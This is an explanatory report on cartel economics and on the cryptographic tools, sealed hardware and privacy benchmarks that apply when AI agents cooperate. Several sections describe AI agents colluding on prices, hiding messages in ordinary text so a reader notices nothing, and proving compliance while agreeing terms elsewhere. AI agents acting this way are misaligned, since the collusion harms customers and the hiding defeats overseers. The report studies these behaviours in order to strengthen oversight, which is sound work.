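
### Reports that nobody can check

George Stigler argued in 1964 that secret price cuts are a cartel's main weakness. A haulier that loses customers can't tell whether a partner has undercut it or demand has fallen. Yu Awaya and Vijay Krishna studied a cartel with this problem in *On Communication and Collusion* (2016). Its firms can't see their rivals' prices or sales, and their own sales are a poor guide to what rivals charge. After each period they tell one another how much they sold, and nobody can verify the figures.

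The reports are useful because firms that charge similar prices tend to have good and bad periods together. Suppose two hauliers' weeks match 95 per cent of the time when both keep to the agreed price. They simultaneously report "good" or "bad" and start a price war if the reports differ. A haulier that has kept to the price does best by telling the truth, since a lie would nearly always cause a mismatch. A haulier that has cut its price has a good week almost regardless of the other's, so it has to guess what the other will report. If it guesses right 70 per cent of the time, cheating raises the risk of a price war from 5 to 30 per cent. Cheating then pays only if the extra profit exceeds a quarter of the cost of a price war.

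Awaya and Krishna found conditions under which such reports allow almost perfect collusion, while every equilibrium without communication falls short of it by a definite amount. The main conditions are that a firm's sales reveal little about its rivals' prices and that firms' sales are strongly correlated when their prices are similar.

The two hauliers have to report simultaneously, because one that heard the other's report first could copy it. Cryptographic commitments would prevent this. A secure comparison could go further and reveal only whether the reports match, and in this simple version the cartel would work just as well.

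### When a cartel gains from knowing less

Some cartel members have hidden their individual sales from each other, although Stigler's argument suggests that they should want to see each other's books. In the Italian meetings of a 1990s cartel in isostatic graphite, an industrial material, members passed round a calculator and each secretly added its own sales, so that they learned only the total. European makers of copper plumbing tubes at first put each firm's deliveries into a spreadsheet, but from 1998 they reported to a statistical bureau that returned only totals. These firms were already breaking the law, so a wish to comply with it can't explain why they hid individual figures. Additive secret sharing would have let the graphite cartel compute its total without anyone glimpsing a running total.

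Sugaya and Wolitzky (2018), in *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels*, model a cartel in which each firm has a home market where its costs are lowest. Demand in each market changes over time. The firms' joint profit is highest when each charges the monopoly price at home and stays out of the other markets. Information about rivals can help the cartel detect cheating and set prices, but a firm that wants to cheat can also use it to choose which markets to raid and how far to undercut.

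Their main theorem covers cases where the first two benefits are absent: each firm can always tell when another enters its home market, and it needs no information about foreign markets to set its own price. The theorem also assumes that firms can observe each other's costs, which lets them punish a cheat as harshly as possible, though a variant drops this assumption. Under these conditions, more detailed information never makes the agreement easier to sustain, and under some further technical conditions always makes it harder.

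One of their examples has ten markets, half with high demand and half with low at any time. Suppose demand has a 90 per cent chance of staying the same from one period to the next. A firm earns about 3.1 per period at home on average. By their formulas, a firm that raided the other nine markets at the most tempting moment would gain about 12.7 if it had seen every rival's past prices and sales. If it had seen only the industry total, it would gain about 10.4, because it would have to guess how far to undercut in most markets. Secrecy therefore makes the agreement only slightly easier to sustain in this example. The agreement holds if firms value next period's profit at least 79 per cent as much as this period's when they see only totals, compared with 82 per cent when they see everything.

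If firms can't always detect entry, or if news from other markets helps them set their own prices, a moderate amount of information may be best for the cartel. Duclaux and colleagues found that transparency helped their programs cooperate. Those programs learned how a partner would respond to them, whereas these firms learn where cheating would be most profitable.

The historical evidence fits the model but does not confirm it. Of four cartels that relied heavily on totals, three also divided up markets, compared with ten of twenty others. Sugaya and Wolitzky call this evidence weak and acknowledge a simpler explanation, that firms report more willingly when rivals will not see their individual figures. *The Value of Privacy in Cartels* (Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner, 2026) describes a case that matches the model more closely, a ring of bidders that rigged auctions. When the ring feared defection,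 it hid the planned winning bid from the members meant to lose. A defector then had to guess how low to bid and might break the agreement without winning the contract.

Awaya and Krishna (2020) note in *Information exchange in cartels* that competition authorities regard exchanges of firms' costs, prices or sales as anticompetitive, but that exchanging aggregate information is legal. They also report that Japan's competition authority refused to allow even totals in the titanium sponge industry, because the industry had only two firms and each could subtract its own figure to find the other's. Wolitzky told MIT News that firms accused of price-fixing sometimes argue in their defence that they shared little information. Under these models, that is a poor defence, even for agents that can prove they exchanged only a total.

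### An intermediary that knows more than its clients

A third party can also choose what to tell each firm. In another example from Sugaya and Wolitzky, firm 2 would enter firm 1's market whenever it knew that firm 1's price was high. A mediator tells firm 1 to alternate between high and low prices and doesn't tell firm 2 which periods have high prices. Firm 2 never thinks a high price more than 50 per cent likely, so it stays out. The proof applies only to very impatient firms, which value next period's profit at between 14.8 and 14.9 per cent of this period's. It shows that such an arrangement is possible but gives little reason to think it is common.

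*Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) presents a more practical model, prompted by pricing software that serves competing firms, such as RealPage's for landlords. In the model, an intermediary sees demand, which the firms don't, and tells them whatever will maximise their joint profit.

A small example shows why hiding demand is profitable. Two firms sell the same service at no cost. At a price of p, customers buy s − p units, where s is 12 in a good week and 8 in a bad one, with equal probability. A monopolist would charge 6 in a good week and earn 36, and charge 4 in a bad week and earn 16. Suppose each firm values next week's profit at 55 per cent of this week's. If both know that the week is good and charge 6, a firm that undercuts slightly gains 18 and loses future profits worth only about 15.9, so the agreement fails. To sustain the agreement, the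 firms would have to cut their good-week price to about 2.70, and their joint profit would average about 20.6 a week.

If the intermediary instead hides the demand and recommends a price of 5 every week, joint profit averages 25. A firm that undercuts would now gain 12.5 on average and lose about 15.3, so neither firm does. Customers pay more in both kinds of week, and in a bad week they pay more than a monopolist would charge.

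In the full model, the best policy is to reveal demand when it is below a certain level and otherwise say only that it is above that level. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that a more accurate algorithm hurts consumers whenever better information would hurt them under a monopoly. The best policy depends on the market. If firms sell differentiated products, the intermediary may reveal the lowest and highest levels of demand and hide those in between. If each firm's demand varies but the total doesn't, Joseph Harrington and Juan Ortner find in another model that full disclosure is most profitable.

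Human intermediaries have long helped cartels. Rahman (2014), in *The Power of Communication*, shows that a trade association can make collusion enforceable by relaying messages between firms, in a market where earlier work had found collusion impossible. The European Commission prosecuted AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consulting firm, for facilitating several cartels. A program in a trusted execution environment (TEE) could play a similar role for AI agents. Attestation would let every member check that the program followed the agreed disclosure rule, and the intermediary would have no employees for investigators to question.

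### Protocols that forbid side messages

Standard definitions of secure computation assume that dishonest parties are already working together, so they don't require protocols to prevent those parties from coordinating. This would be a serious omission in poker, where two players who secretly compare hands have a large advantage over the rest.

*Collusion-Free Protocols* (Lepinski, Micali and shelat, 2005) compares a protocol with a stricter ideal, in which each player is in a sealed room and can communicate only with a trusted mediator. A protocol is collusion-free if dishonest players can coordinate no better than they could from those rooms. They may still plan a strategy beforehand and share what they learned afterwards.

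Ordinary protocols fail this test because their messages contain random numbers, and a player can choose those numbers to signal to a partner. But secrecy requires randomness, so Lepinski and colleagues have the players generate all of it before the cards are dealt, when they have nothing useful to signal. During the game, all messages are public, and each move a player can make has exactly one valid message. The player proves in zero knowledge that the message is valid, and the honest players stop the game if they receive an invalid one.

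The preparation stage needs physical envelopes. Without them, two partners could agree on their secret keys in advance, and one could then read what the other's proofs were supposed to hide. With envelopes, each player's keys depend partly on random strings that the honest players supply and a partner cannot see. Lepinski and colleagues proved that public messages alone aren't enough for every game of this kind, and that the guarantee can fail for games that may go on forever or that include hidden moves. Their protocol works for poker if players announce which cards they are replacing, but no such protocol exists if they announce only how many.

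In *Collusion-Free Multiparty Computation in the Mediated Model*, Alwen, Katz and colleagues replaced the envelopes with a mediator that carries every message. The mediator and each agent jointly compute the agent's next message in encrypted form. The mediator then sends the other agents fresh commitments to it, so nothing the sender hid in the message reaches a partner. If an agent quits, the others learn only that somebody quit, and only at the end. If the mediator is dishonest, the agents can collude through it, but it still can't read their private inputs.

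Participants must have no other means of communication. An Israeli health fund once came close to this in an auction for insurance companies by seating the bidders in separate rooms, searching them for phones and sending an auctioneer from room to room. Ciampi, Lu and Zikas object in *Collusion-Preserving Computation without a Mediator* (2020) that all the earlier schemes rely on unrealistic conditions such as envelopes, physical presence or extreme isolation.

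Software may be easier to isolate than people, since a platform could run every agent on machines it controls and connect each one only to the mediator. Two agents built on the same language model might still make matching choices without communicating. Collusion-free protocols also forbid only communication beyond the agreed task, so they will still carry out a task that is itself collusive, such as working out how many lorries each haulier should keep in the yard.

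### Showing an overseer only part of the picture

An overseer could instead get a limited view of what agents compute. Suppose a competition authority lets the hauliers find out whether they can jointly carry 20 tonnes, but forbids them to calculate their total capacity. Their agents could run an approved program in a TEE and send the authority the attestation, or use a cryptographic protocol and prove that every message followed the approved rules. South argues that such methods can keep audit trails verifiable and the underlying data private.

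The authority learns which question the agents asked but none of their figures. It has to trust the chip manufacturer or the cryptography, the sources of any signed data, and its own judgement that the question is harmless. That judgement may be the weakest point. Repeated threshold questions can reveal the exact total, so approval would have to specify how often agents may ask and which thresholds they may use. Even an approved answer can help a cartel.

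In a second design, agents commit to a full log of their dealings and encrypt its contents, which the overseer can read only with a warrant or the consent of several trustees. The agents encrypt the contents as well as commit to them because a commitment alone can be opened only by someone who has kept the data, and a guilty agent could delete the data. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) suggest a similar approach for identities, in which an agent could carry a link to a responsible person that only authorised parties can open, for instance for legal action.

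*ETHTID* (2021) describes a way to organise the trustees on the Ethereum blockchain. The members of a council each pay a deposit and jointly create a key that none of them holds in full. Anyone can encrypt a message to the council. At a set time, members publish their parts of the key, and once enough have done so, anyone can reconstruct it. A member that breaks the rules during key creation leaves evidence and loses its deposit as a result, while honest members receive a reward. To use this scheme for oversight, members would have to publish their parts in response to a court order instead of at a set time.

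The overseer learns nothing until the log is opened, and then it learns everything in it. The system relies on the trustees to refuse improper requests and grant proper ones. If any five of nine trustees can open the log, it stays secret even when four are corrupt, and it can be opened even when four refuse. Raising the threshold to seven protects the secret against six corrupt trustees but lets three block an investigation. Releasing *ETHTID*'s key lets anyone read every message encrypted to it, so a warrant against one haulier would expose all the others. An oversight system would need a separate key for each log and a private way to send the key's parts to the court. The log is also useful only if it is complete. Cankaya and colleagues' devices on data cables would help, because the agents would not decide what to record.

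### Making conspirators afraid of each other

Trustees who secretly open a log leave no trace, and the agents it describes may never find out. In *Secret Sharing with Snitching*, Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues (2024) looked for a scheme in which at least one conspirator could always prove what had happened.

Signing each trustee's share doesn't achieve this, because a trustee can remove the signature before passing the share on. Trustees can also feed their shares into a secure computation that reveals the secret, or just the part they want, without any of them seeing another's share. A dishonest dealer who knows all the signed shares could also frame an innocent trustee.

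Their solution makes reconstruction require an enormous number of hash calculations. A single computer can do these quickly, but a secure computation spread across several computers would be far too slow. At least one conspirator must therefore do the work openly on its own machine, which gives it the evidence to prove the offence to a judge, such as a smart contract that confiscates the deposits of the guilty. Even the dealer and all the other trustees together can't frame an honest trustee.

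The overseer learns that trustees broke the rules only if one of them informs. It has to trust that nobody finds a fast way to hash inside a secure computation, and that the deposits are large enough to matter. The scheme fails if one party controls enough shares to reconstruct the secret alone. In an announcement, IACR (2025), the international association of cryptologists, adds that the guarantee requires that no large group of trustees trust one another completely. Ten trustee agents with one owner, or perhaps ten copies of one model, could be such a group. Traceable secret sharing, which Hoffmann develops further in *Traceable Secret Sharing Based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem*, doesn't need an informer. It links leaked shares to the trustees who leaked them, but the investigator must first obtain a program that contains the shares.

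Competition authorities already rely on cartel members' fear of betrayal. Idowu and colleagues cite the European truck cartel, in which MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing the cartel. They propose similar leniency for the first AI agent to report its partners.

Conspirators can respond by penalising informers. *Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality* (2017) considers a client that hires two cloud companies to do the same calculation so that it can compare their answers. The companies can sign a contract that fines either one if it doesn't give the false answer they agreed on. The client therefore offers a third contract to the first company that reports the plot. The informer submits the false answer, which avoids the conspirators' fine, and separately gives the client the correct one. The client then repays any penalty the informer incurs for the false answer. The client spares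 only the first informer, since forgiving both companies would leave nobody to punish.

*Breaking Omertà* (Kelkar, Ganesh and colleagues, 2025) calls conspirators' use of penalties to deter informing "smart collusion". It shows that no whistleblowing scheme is unconditionally secure against smart collusion, even if informers are anonymous and can identify everyone involved, because nobody will inform if the penalty is large enough. It also constructs a scheme that withstands penalties roughly t times as large as the deposits it requires, where t is the number of trustees needed to reconstruct the secret. With t = 10, deposits of £1,000 would be effective against penalties of up to about £10,000. The outcome depends on which side can commit more money, and a cartel with a valuable secret may be able to outspend the overseer.

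Snitching schemes have a narrow purpose. If bidders give their sealed bids to trustees, the scheme deters the trustees from opening the bids early, but it doesn't stop two bidders from telling each other what they plan to bid.

### What happens outside the declared protocol

The same objection applies to every proof of good behaviour described here. For example, the hauliers' agents can prove that they ran only the approved capacity check, then agree on prices in an ordinary chat. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues warn that agents can hide messages in ordinary text so well that even an overseer who reads everything notices nothing suspicious.

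Lepinski and colleagues answer a version of this objection. Their protocols can't stop poker players from winking, coughing or timing their messages, but players who could once cheat through the protocol itself must now use an outside channel, so an overseer has less to watch. How much this helps depends on whether the overseer can close or monitor those other channels. It may help a great deal on a platform where agents can send only a price and a quantity, but it will help much less if they can negotiate in prose.

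In the cartel models, a cartel may need only one word or one total, so reading messages would probably not be enough anyway. Authorities also look for signs of collusion in prices and bids, and Idowu and colleagues describe how authorities use statistical screens to choose which firms to audit. An unusual price pattern is rarely proof by itself, because honest firms with the same costs may also charge similar prices. If a screen raises suspicion, the authority could open an escrowed log. Without escrow, the same cryptography might leave the authority with only the prices as evidence.

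## Prototypes: cost and leakage

Researchers have built prototypes to find out how long a protocol takes to run and what a language model might reveal in its answers, since a security proof shows neither. Agents can compare a secret total with a limit in milliseconds, but running even a small language model under encryption takes a minute or more for each word. Sealed hardware can run the same model at close to normal speed, though with weaker guarantees.

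### Scheduling without revealing preferences

Long before language models, researchers were building software agents that could plan together while keeping their information private. Their standard problem is distributed constraint optimisation, in which each agent controls one choice and some pairs of agents incur a cost that depends on both their choices. The group looks for the combination with the lowest total cost. Suppose the three hauliers share a depot and each must pick a loading time. A and B know how much it costs them to load at the same time but don't want C to know, and no firm wants the others to see its timetable.

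*Protecting Privacy through Distributed Computation in Multi-agent Decision Making* (Léauté and Faltings, 2014) distinguishes four kinds of secret in such problems: which other agents are involved, which agents' choices affect each other, what the costs are and what each agent finally chooses. The algorithm in *A Privacy Preserving Collusion Secure DCOP Algorithm* (Tassa, Grinshpoun and Yanai, 2019) protects the last three, even if almost half the agents pool what they know. Earlier private algorithms for this problem relied on agents not colluding.

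Their algorithm, PC-SyncBB, builds on a search method called branch and bound. A tries a loading time, then B, then C, and the group tracks the cheapest complete timetable found so far. If that timetable costs 12 and the times A and B chose already cost 13, B moves on to its next option without trying any of C's. The search still finds the cheapest timetable because it skips only options that cannot beat the best one found.

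In the private version, the agents hold these totals as additive shares, as in the capacity sum, so no agent knows them. When B picks a time, A and B need shares of the cost of their two choices, but neither may learn what the other chose. A has already sent B a list of encrypted digits, with a 1 for the time A chose and a 0 for each of the others, say (0, 1, 0). Given B's choice, the costs for A's three options are 2, 8 and 3. B picks a random number, 5, and subtracts it from each cost to get −3, 3 and −2. It then multiplies each result by the matching encrypted digit and adds up the products, which this type of encryption allows without decrypting anything. B sends A the result, an encrypted 3. A decrypts it and keeps the 3 as its share, while B keeps the 5. The two shares add up to the true cost of 8, but neither agent can work that out from its own share.

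All the agents then use secure computation to learn only whether the current total is below the best so far. Tassa and colleagues found that one comparison on Amazon servers in a single data centre took about 7 milliseconds for 5 agents and 139 for 19. Nearly all of this time went to preparation, which agents can do before they know their inputs. Agents on distant machines would wait longer for one another's messages.

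The number of comparisons is a bigger problem. If each agent has six options, there are 7,776 possible timetables for five agents and about 10 million for nine. Pruning removes many of them, but the running time still rose steeply with the number of agents, and the tests on random problems went no further than nine. In a test with seven agents, a private algorithm without protection against collusion took roughly 100 times as long as an unprotected search, and PC-SyncBB took roughly 100 times as long as that private algorithm.

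The search still leaks some information. Agents learn when a branch fails or a new best timetable appears, although each agent tries its own options in a secret random order so that the others can't tell which option was responsible. Tassa and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm may also reveal a little about which agents affect each other, which they accept because perfect privacy would be much slower. They also assume that agents follow the protocol. A later journal version, *PC-SyncBB*, describes a variant that withstands coalitions of any size but relies on an outside committee of mediators with an honest majority.

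### Running a language model under encryption

PC-SyncBB needs numerical preferences, but much of what agents know is in emails, contracts and other prose. To process prose privately without trusting anyone's hardware, the agents would have to run a language model under secure computation. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token takes billions of multiplications.

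PUMA, which splits the data among three servers, was the first system tested on a model with 7 billion parameters. It needed about 5 minutes per token, according to *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security methods for hosted models. Duddu and He (2026) report in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* that BumbleBee, which needs only two parties, took about 8 minutes per token. They also report that two earlier systems, Iron and BOLT, had to exchange about 285 and 60 gigabytes of messages, respectively.

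Fully homomorphic encryption avoids most of this communication because a single server computes on encrypted data. However, each calculation uses up some of the ciphertext's capacity for further ones, so the server must refresh it through a slow step called bootstrapping. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of bootstrapping steps and stores encrypted results from earlier tokens for reuse. On a graphics processor (GPU), it takes less than 100 seconds per token for Llama-3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. At 100 seconds per token, a 200-token reply would take about five and a half hours.

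Other recent figures are hard to compare with this one. *MOAI* (2026) lists a total of 27 GPU-seconds for the same model, but that total covers only one of the model's 32 layers. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (2026) describes a system that also chooses each token under encryption, so the client can go offline until the whole reply is ready. The system needs 544 seconds per token for GPT-2 small, a much smaller model from 2019. For Llama-3-8B, bootstrapping alone would take an estimated 26 minutes per token.

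Another active approach splits the work between two servers that don't collude. Ma, Li and Schmid (2026), in *FuseFSS*, made such a system 1.24 to 1.5 times as fast as the previous best on older kinds of model. *From Models to Services* still puts the delay of cryptographic methods orders of magnitude above that of ordinary use. These systems also mostly address an easier problem than the hauliers' one, because they protect a single client's text from the servers, whereas a negotiation involves secrets from several principals.

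### Proving which model produced an answer

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular model produced a particular output without revealing the model's weights. An agent could use one to convince an overseer that it had run an approved model. The zkLLM system, which Haochen Sun and colleagues published in 2024, took under 15 minutes to prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter model, and the proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes. The prover therefore does most of the computation, which makes such proofs more practical for an occasional audit than for every message in a negotiation.

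Checking takes much less computation if the weights don't have to stay secret. In *Maverick* (2026), a client leaves the model's large matrix multiplications to a server and verifies the results. A laptop could use a 400-billion-parameter version of Llama 4 this way at 7 to 15 tokens per second, and a desktop computer with a 16-gigabyte GPU could do so at 24 to 33. *Maverick* is slower when it also hides the client's input, but it is still 10 to 12 times as fast as a rival system if the client has prepared random masks in advance.

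Neither method shows that the model's answer is correct or fair.

### Encrypting what an agent handles

Encryption takes much less computation if it protects the data an agent passes on instead of the model's calculations. *AgentCrypt* (Karthikeyan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach because it assumes that agents will make mistakes. A language model decides what to fetch from a database, but ordinary software outside the model encrypts whatever leaves. The model can't turn this software off.

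The current version of AgentCrypt has three levels. Level 1 has no protection and is meant for public information. At level 2, every item in the database has a policy that lists who may read it, and the software encrypts the item so that only those people can. Suppose an agent in the personnel department asks for Aron's salary to send to his manager, Alice, and the database agent fetches Aaron's by mistake. Alice can't read the figure she receives, because only Aaron's manager can decrypt it.

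Level 3 also allows calculations, but by default only someone entitled to see every input can read the result. Karthikeyan and colleagues explain why with another salary example. Alice may see her own salary and Bob's, but not Charlie's. She requests a calculation that returns her own salary if Charlie earns more than 100,000, and Bob's otherwise. She is allowed to see either salary, but which one she receives would tell her whether Charlie earns more than 100,000.

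This rule would be too strict for the hauliers. No firm may see all three capacities, so none could read the answer "yes". AgentCrypt also has a level at which administrators can approve particular calculations, such as averages, and decide who may read the results. At this level the database agent normally works on unencrypted data, so the firms would also have to trust whoever runs the encrypting software. Fully homomorphic encryption can let the agent calculate without seeing the data, but sorting 50 encrypted numbers took about 150 seconds.

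The benchmark has 914 scenarios based on American and European privacy laws. GPT-4o generated them and people checked them. The agents did the right thing in 84 per cent of the scenarios, and no one could read protected data without permission in any of the 914.

The 84 per cent is less informative than it looks because the total appears to count the same 144 scenarios four times, once for each kind of accidental error. The agents avoided each kind at least 94 per cent of the time. In the other 338 scenarios, which include attacks and long chains of agents, they succeeded only about 63 per cent of the time. They succeeded in 10 per cent of the conversations where private details might leak, and in none of the 12 scenarios modelled on two real attacks.

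The perfect privacy score follows mainly from the design, since an encrypted record sent to the wrong person doesn't count as a leak. Still, the protection held when the agent failed. In another test, an agent assigned to block improper requests stopped direct questions about other people, but let through requests for the identity of whoever had the highest or lowest score, even though its instructions forbade this. The encryption still prevented a leak.

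The guarantee covers only data with correct policies. The software stops with an error if an item has no policy, but it encrypts the item for the wrong people if the policy is wrong. A haulier would need to tag everything sensitive, including an instruction to its agent to accept any rate above £700.

### A shared model as mediator

Suppose the hauliers want to know whether any of their customer contracts forbids a joint delivery. This question would be very hard to write as a circuit for secure computation, but a language model could answer it by reading the contracts. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes using such a model as a trusted mediator.

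Shumailov and colleagues illustrate the idea with Yao's two millionaires. Both millionaires agree on a model, a prompt asking which of two numbers is larger, a rule that each input must be a whole number of limited size, and "first" and "second" as the only permitted outputs. The model must keep no memory of the exchange, and information must flow only along agreed routes that both parties can check. The researchers imagine a dedicated chip that the parties X-ray, place in a cage that blocks radio signals, and switch off after each use.

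The limit on outputs is a strong protection even if someone tricks the model, because a choice between two words can reveal at most one bit per use. A free-text answer has no such tight limit, so the parties must rely on the model to withhold private information. Shumailov and colleagues accept that their guarantees are weaker than cryptographic ones. Human language is often too imprecise for anyone to define the right answer mathematically, let alone prove that the model will give it.

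The parties must also choose between an open model and one with secret weights. They can verify an open model in full, but an attacker can study its weights to find inputs that fool it. Secret weights make such attacks harder, but they also make the model harder to verify.

### A working version in sealed hardware

Duddu and He built such a mediator inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), using an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100 GPU. Their mediator uses a single model to serve everyone, whereas in the bargaining model of Stephenson and colleagues, each side had its own agent inside the TEE. Duddu and He tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on three tasks.

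In the first task, one party supplies a private document and others ask questions about it. In the second, several parties supply private lists and learn only which categories the lists have in common. For example, one bank's list of suspicious accounts might include a "shell company routing funds" and another's a "front business with pass-through transfers". An exact comparison would find no match, but a language model can recognise that both describe the same kind of scheme. The third task is to answer questions using a private database.

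Sealed hardware doesn't stop a model from repeating secrets in its answers, so Duddu and He added two defences. They first trained each model by altering its internal activity in the way most likely to cause a leak and rewarding it for keeping the secret. A separate model, Qwen3-8B, then checks every answer and rewrites any that still seem to reveal something. The table shows how often hostile questions extracted a secret, either verbatim or paraphrased. Each range covers the three models.

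| Task | No defence | After training | With training, checking and rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a document | 59–100% | 12–21% | 1–3% |
| Common categories | 49–100% | 9–13% | 2–4% |
| Database questions | 80–100% | 4–23% | 0–3% |

Training alone sometimes increased leakage. In Duddu and He's tests, it raised one model's leak rate from 67 to 89 per cent on requests to describe or spell out secrets from the database. Checking and rewriting lowered the rate to 5 per cent.

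The defences usually reduce accuracy only slightly. On a scale from 0 to 1 that measures overlap with the correct answer, most scores fell by less than 0.04, but one model's score fell from 0.78 to 0.64 on common categories. Scores on unrelated general-knowledge and common-sense questions fell by 0.6 to 5.3 percentage points. The models made many mistakes even without the defences, with scores between 0.64 and 0.81, whereas a cryptographic protocol that adds up capacities has no comparable error rate.

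For questions about a document, an answer took about 2 to 3 seconds, the check took another 8.6 seconds, and a rewrite, if needed, took 29.4 seconds. The time a model takes could reveal the length of its answer, and so perhaps how many categories the lists share. Duddu and He therefore padded every output to the same length and removed the padding afterwards.

Database questions need a further precaution because the machine's owner might see which records the model reads, even without being able to read their contents. An observer who guessed the relevant record from this pattern was right 63 per cent of the time. Duddu and He therefore had the model read every record for every question, which reduced the figure to 5 per cent. The time required grows in proportion to the size of the database. At about 2 seconds per record, 100,000 records would take more than two days, although several parties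 can share one pass.

The system also produces attestations that tie each answer to a particular model, prompt and set of inputs. They add very little time, apart from about a minute at startup to fingerprint the model. An overseer such as a regulator can check them without seeing the private inputs, because they contain only fingerprints of those inputs. To rule out a collusive question, a competition authority would still have to see the prompt or approve it in advance.

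### What the leakage tests may miss

The leakage figures cover only secrets that a standard detection program identified: names, places, dates, email addresses and phone numbers. Duddu and He point out that the true leakage rate could be higher. These categories don't include a haulier's spare capacity or lowest acceptable price, so the tests provide little evidence about leakage of the secrets that matter most in a negotiation.

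Another weakness is that Qwen3-8B also made the final judgment of whether an answer leaked a secret in other words. If the model misses a subtle hint when it checks the answer, it may miss the same hint when it scores the result. The count of secrets repeated word for word avoids this problem because it uses simple text matching.

Small leak rates also add up over repeated questions. If each hostile question had an independent 2 per cent chance of success, an agent that asked 50 would have a 64 per cent chance of learning at least one secret. Karthikeyan and colleagues argue that no rate above zero is acceptable in medicine or finance. That seems too strict as a general rule, since human staff also leak secrets, but it is reasonable when attackers can automate their attempts. Limiting the number of questions would help, as it would with repeated secure computations.

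### Speed and physical attacks

TEEs are attractive mainly because they are fast. Duddu and He cite benchmarks in which a TEE slowed a language model by less than 7 per cent. In *SpliTEE* (2026), a TEE without a GPU was about 14 times slower than an unprotected GPU, but an ordinary processor was already 13 times slower, so most of the delay came from the missing GPU. *EnclaveX* (2026) found that a protected GPU has high overhead for short inputs and small batches, but the overhead falls as inputs and batches grow. Agents that exchange short messages may therefore slow down more than the usual benchmarks suggest.

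The hardware is vulnerable to attackers who have physical access to it. In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that use a small device placed between a server's processor and its memory. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, used about $50 of parts to redirect protected memory on Intel and AMD machines. WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue, relied on Intel's memory encryption always turning the same data at the same location into the same ciphertext. The researchers watched for repeats to recover the key that a machine uses to sign attestations. TEE.fail extended this approach to newer memory and to Intel TDX, the technology that Duddu and He use. It also made it possible to make unprotected AI workloads appear to be running in Nvidia's protected mode.

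A stolen signing key is worse than a leak from one machine because the thief can sign an attestation for any program. A haulier's agent could then find the signature valid and send its secrets to a computer with no protection. Forged attestations would also undermine promises that depend on a TEE, such as C's promise to let a sealed program control its bookings.

Intel and AMD replied that their products aren't designed to stop attackers with this kind of physical access. Intel noted that some newer chips have an integrity check that helps against Battering RAM. Software updates can't fully fix memory encryption that repeats itself, so the hardware has to change. Until it does, security depends partly on who can reach the machine. Duddu and He assume that the server is untrusted, but they leave side-channel attacks on TEEs out of scope and don't consider an owner who attaches a device to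 the server's memory. None of the hauliers should therefore host the mediator. A large cloud company with guarded buildings would be a safer host, but the hauliers would have to trust it as well as the chip maker.

### Choosing between the tools

The cost of a language model in the table is for the systems described above.

| | Secure computation | Zero-knowledge proof | TEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it hides | Each party's inputs and all intermediate results | The evidence for a statement, such as a model's weights | The data and calculations inside the hardware |
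| From whom | The other parties and any servers that help | Whoever checks the proof, but not the prover | The machine's owner and the other parties |
| What users must trust | Hard mathematical problems or enough honest parties, depending on the protocol | Hard mathematical problems, and whoever signed the underlying facts | The chip maker, the program and anyone with physical access |
| What can still leak | Whatever the output implies | Whatever the statement implies | Whatever the output implies, plus timing and memory patterns unless designers hide them |
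| Cost of a simple calculation | 7 to 139 milliseconds per comparison for 5 to 19 agents | Milliseconds for a basic proof such as Schnorr's | Close to that of ordinary software |
| Cost of a language model | Just under 100 seconds per token at best, with 8 billion parameters | Up to 15 minutes per proof, with 13 billion parameters | Often less than 7% extra, but more for short messages |

Agents can often avoid running a shared model. Each haulier's agent can reduce the firm's bookings to one number on the firm's own computers, and a secure computation can then combine the three numbers in milliseconds. Shumailov and colleagues suggest a related approach, in which a shared model works out what calculation the parties need and cryptography carries it out. A shared model is hard to avoid only when the task requires reading several parties' documents together, for example to judge whether two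 secret research plans overlap. Even then, the parties can limit its answer to "yes" or "no".

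## Experiments on keeping secrets while cooperating

Most language-model agents coordinate in ordinary prose without any of these tools, and often a secret's only protection is an instruction such as "do not reveal our spare capacity". A cryptographic tool is worth using only if it protects secrets better than such instructions do. To measure how well instructions work, researchers give agents invented secrets and a task, then search the conversations for the secrets. The results vary widely, partly because the studies define a leak differently.

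### Messages that nobody checks

Haulier C might use one agent to take bookings and another to plan routes. When the booking agent hands over a job, it may include the customer's whole file, although the route planner needs only two addresses. The customer sees only a confirmation, so they don't learn that the file was shared.

*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) measured this kind of oversharing in 1,000 invented scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. A typical scenario had 29 private fields, such as a diagnosis or an account number, but the task required only three. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did each task both as a single agent and as a coordinator with one worker, which produced 4,979 usable pairs of runs. A run counted as a leak if even one field appeared, word for word or paraphrased, where the task didn't require it.

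| Where the researchers looked | Runs with a leak |
|---|---|
| Final answer of a single agent | 43.2% |
| Final answer of two agents | 27.2% |
| Messages between the two agents | 68.8% |
| Memory shared by the two agents | 46.7% |

In 41.7 per cent of the two-agent runs, private information leaked in the messages or memory but not in the final answer, so an overseer who read only final answers would have missed it. Every model leaked more in messages than in final answers, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (28.1 per cent in messages against 3.3 per cent in final answers) to Mistral Large (96.2 against 47.5 per cent).

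Both agents worked for the same organisation, so these figures show excessive sharing rather than disclosure to a rival. El Yagoubi and colleagues count it as leakage because data-protection laws also restrict internal sharing, and because every extra copy gives an intruder more to steal.

Half the scenarios included an attack, which counted as successful if anything leaked during the run, whether or not the attack caused the leak. Attacks on coordination, which exploit the trust between agents, succeeded in 82.9 per cent of 252 tests, compared with 79 to 80 per cent for other kinds. Messages leaked in 69.3 per cent of runs without an attacker and 66.3 per cent of runs with the strongest attackers, so the attacks seem to have caused little additional leakage.

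### Two owners and one task

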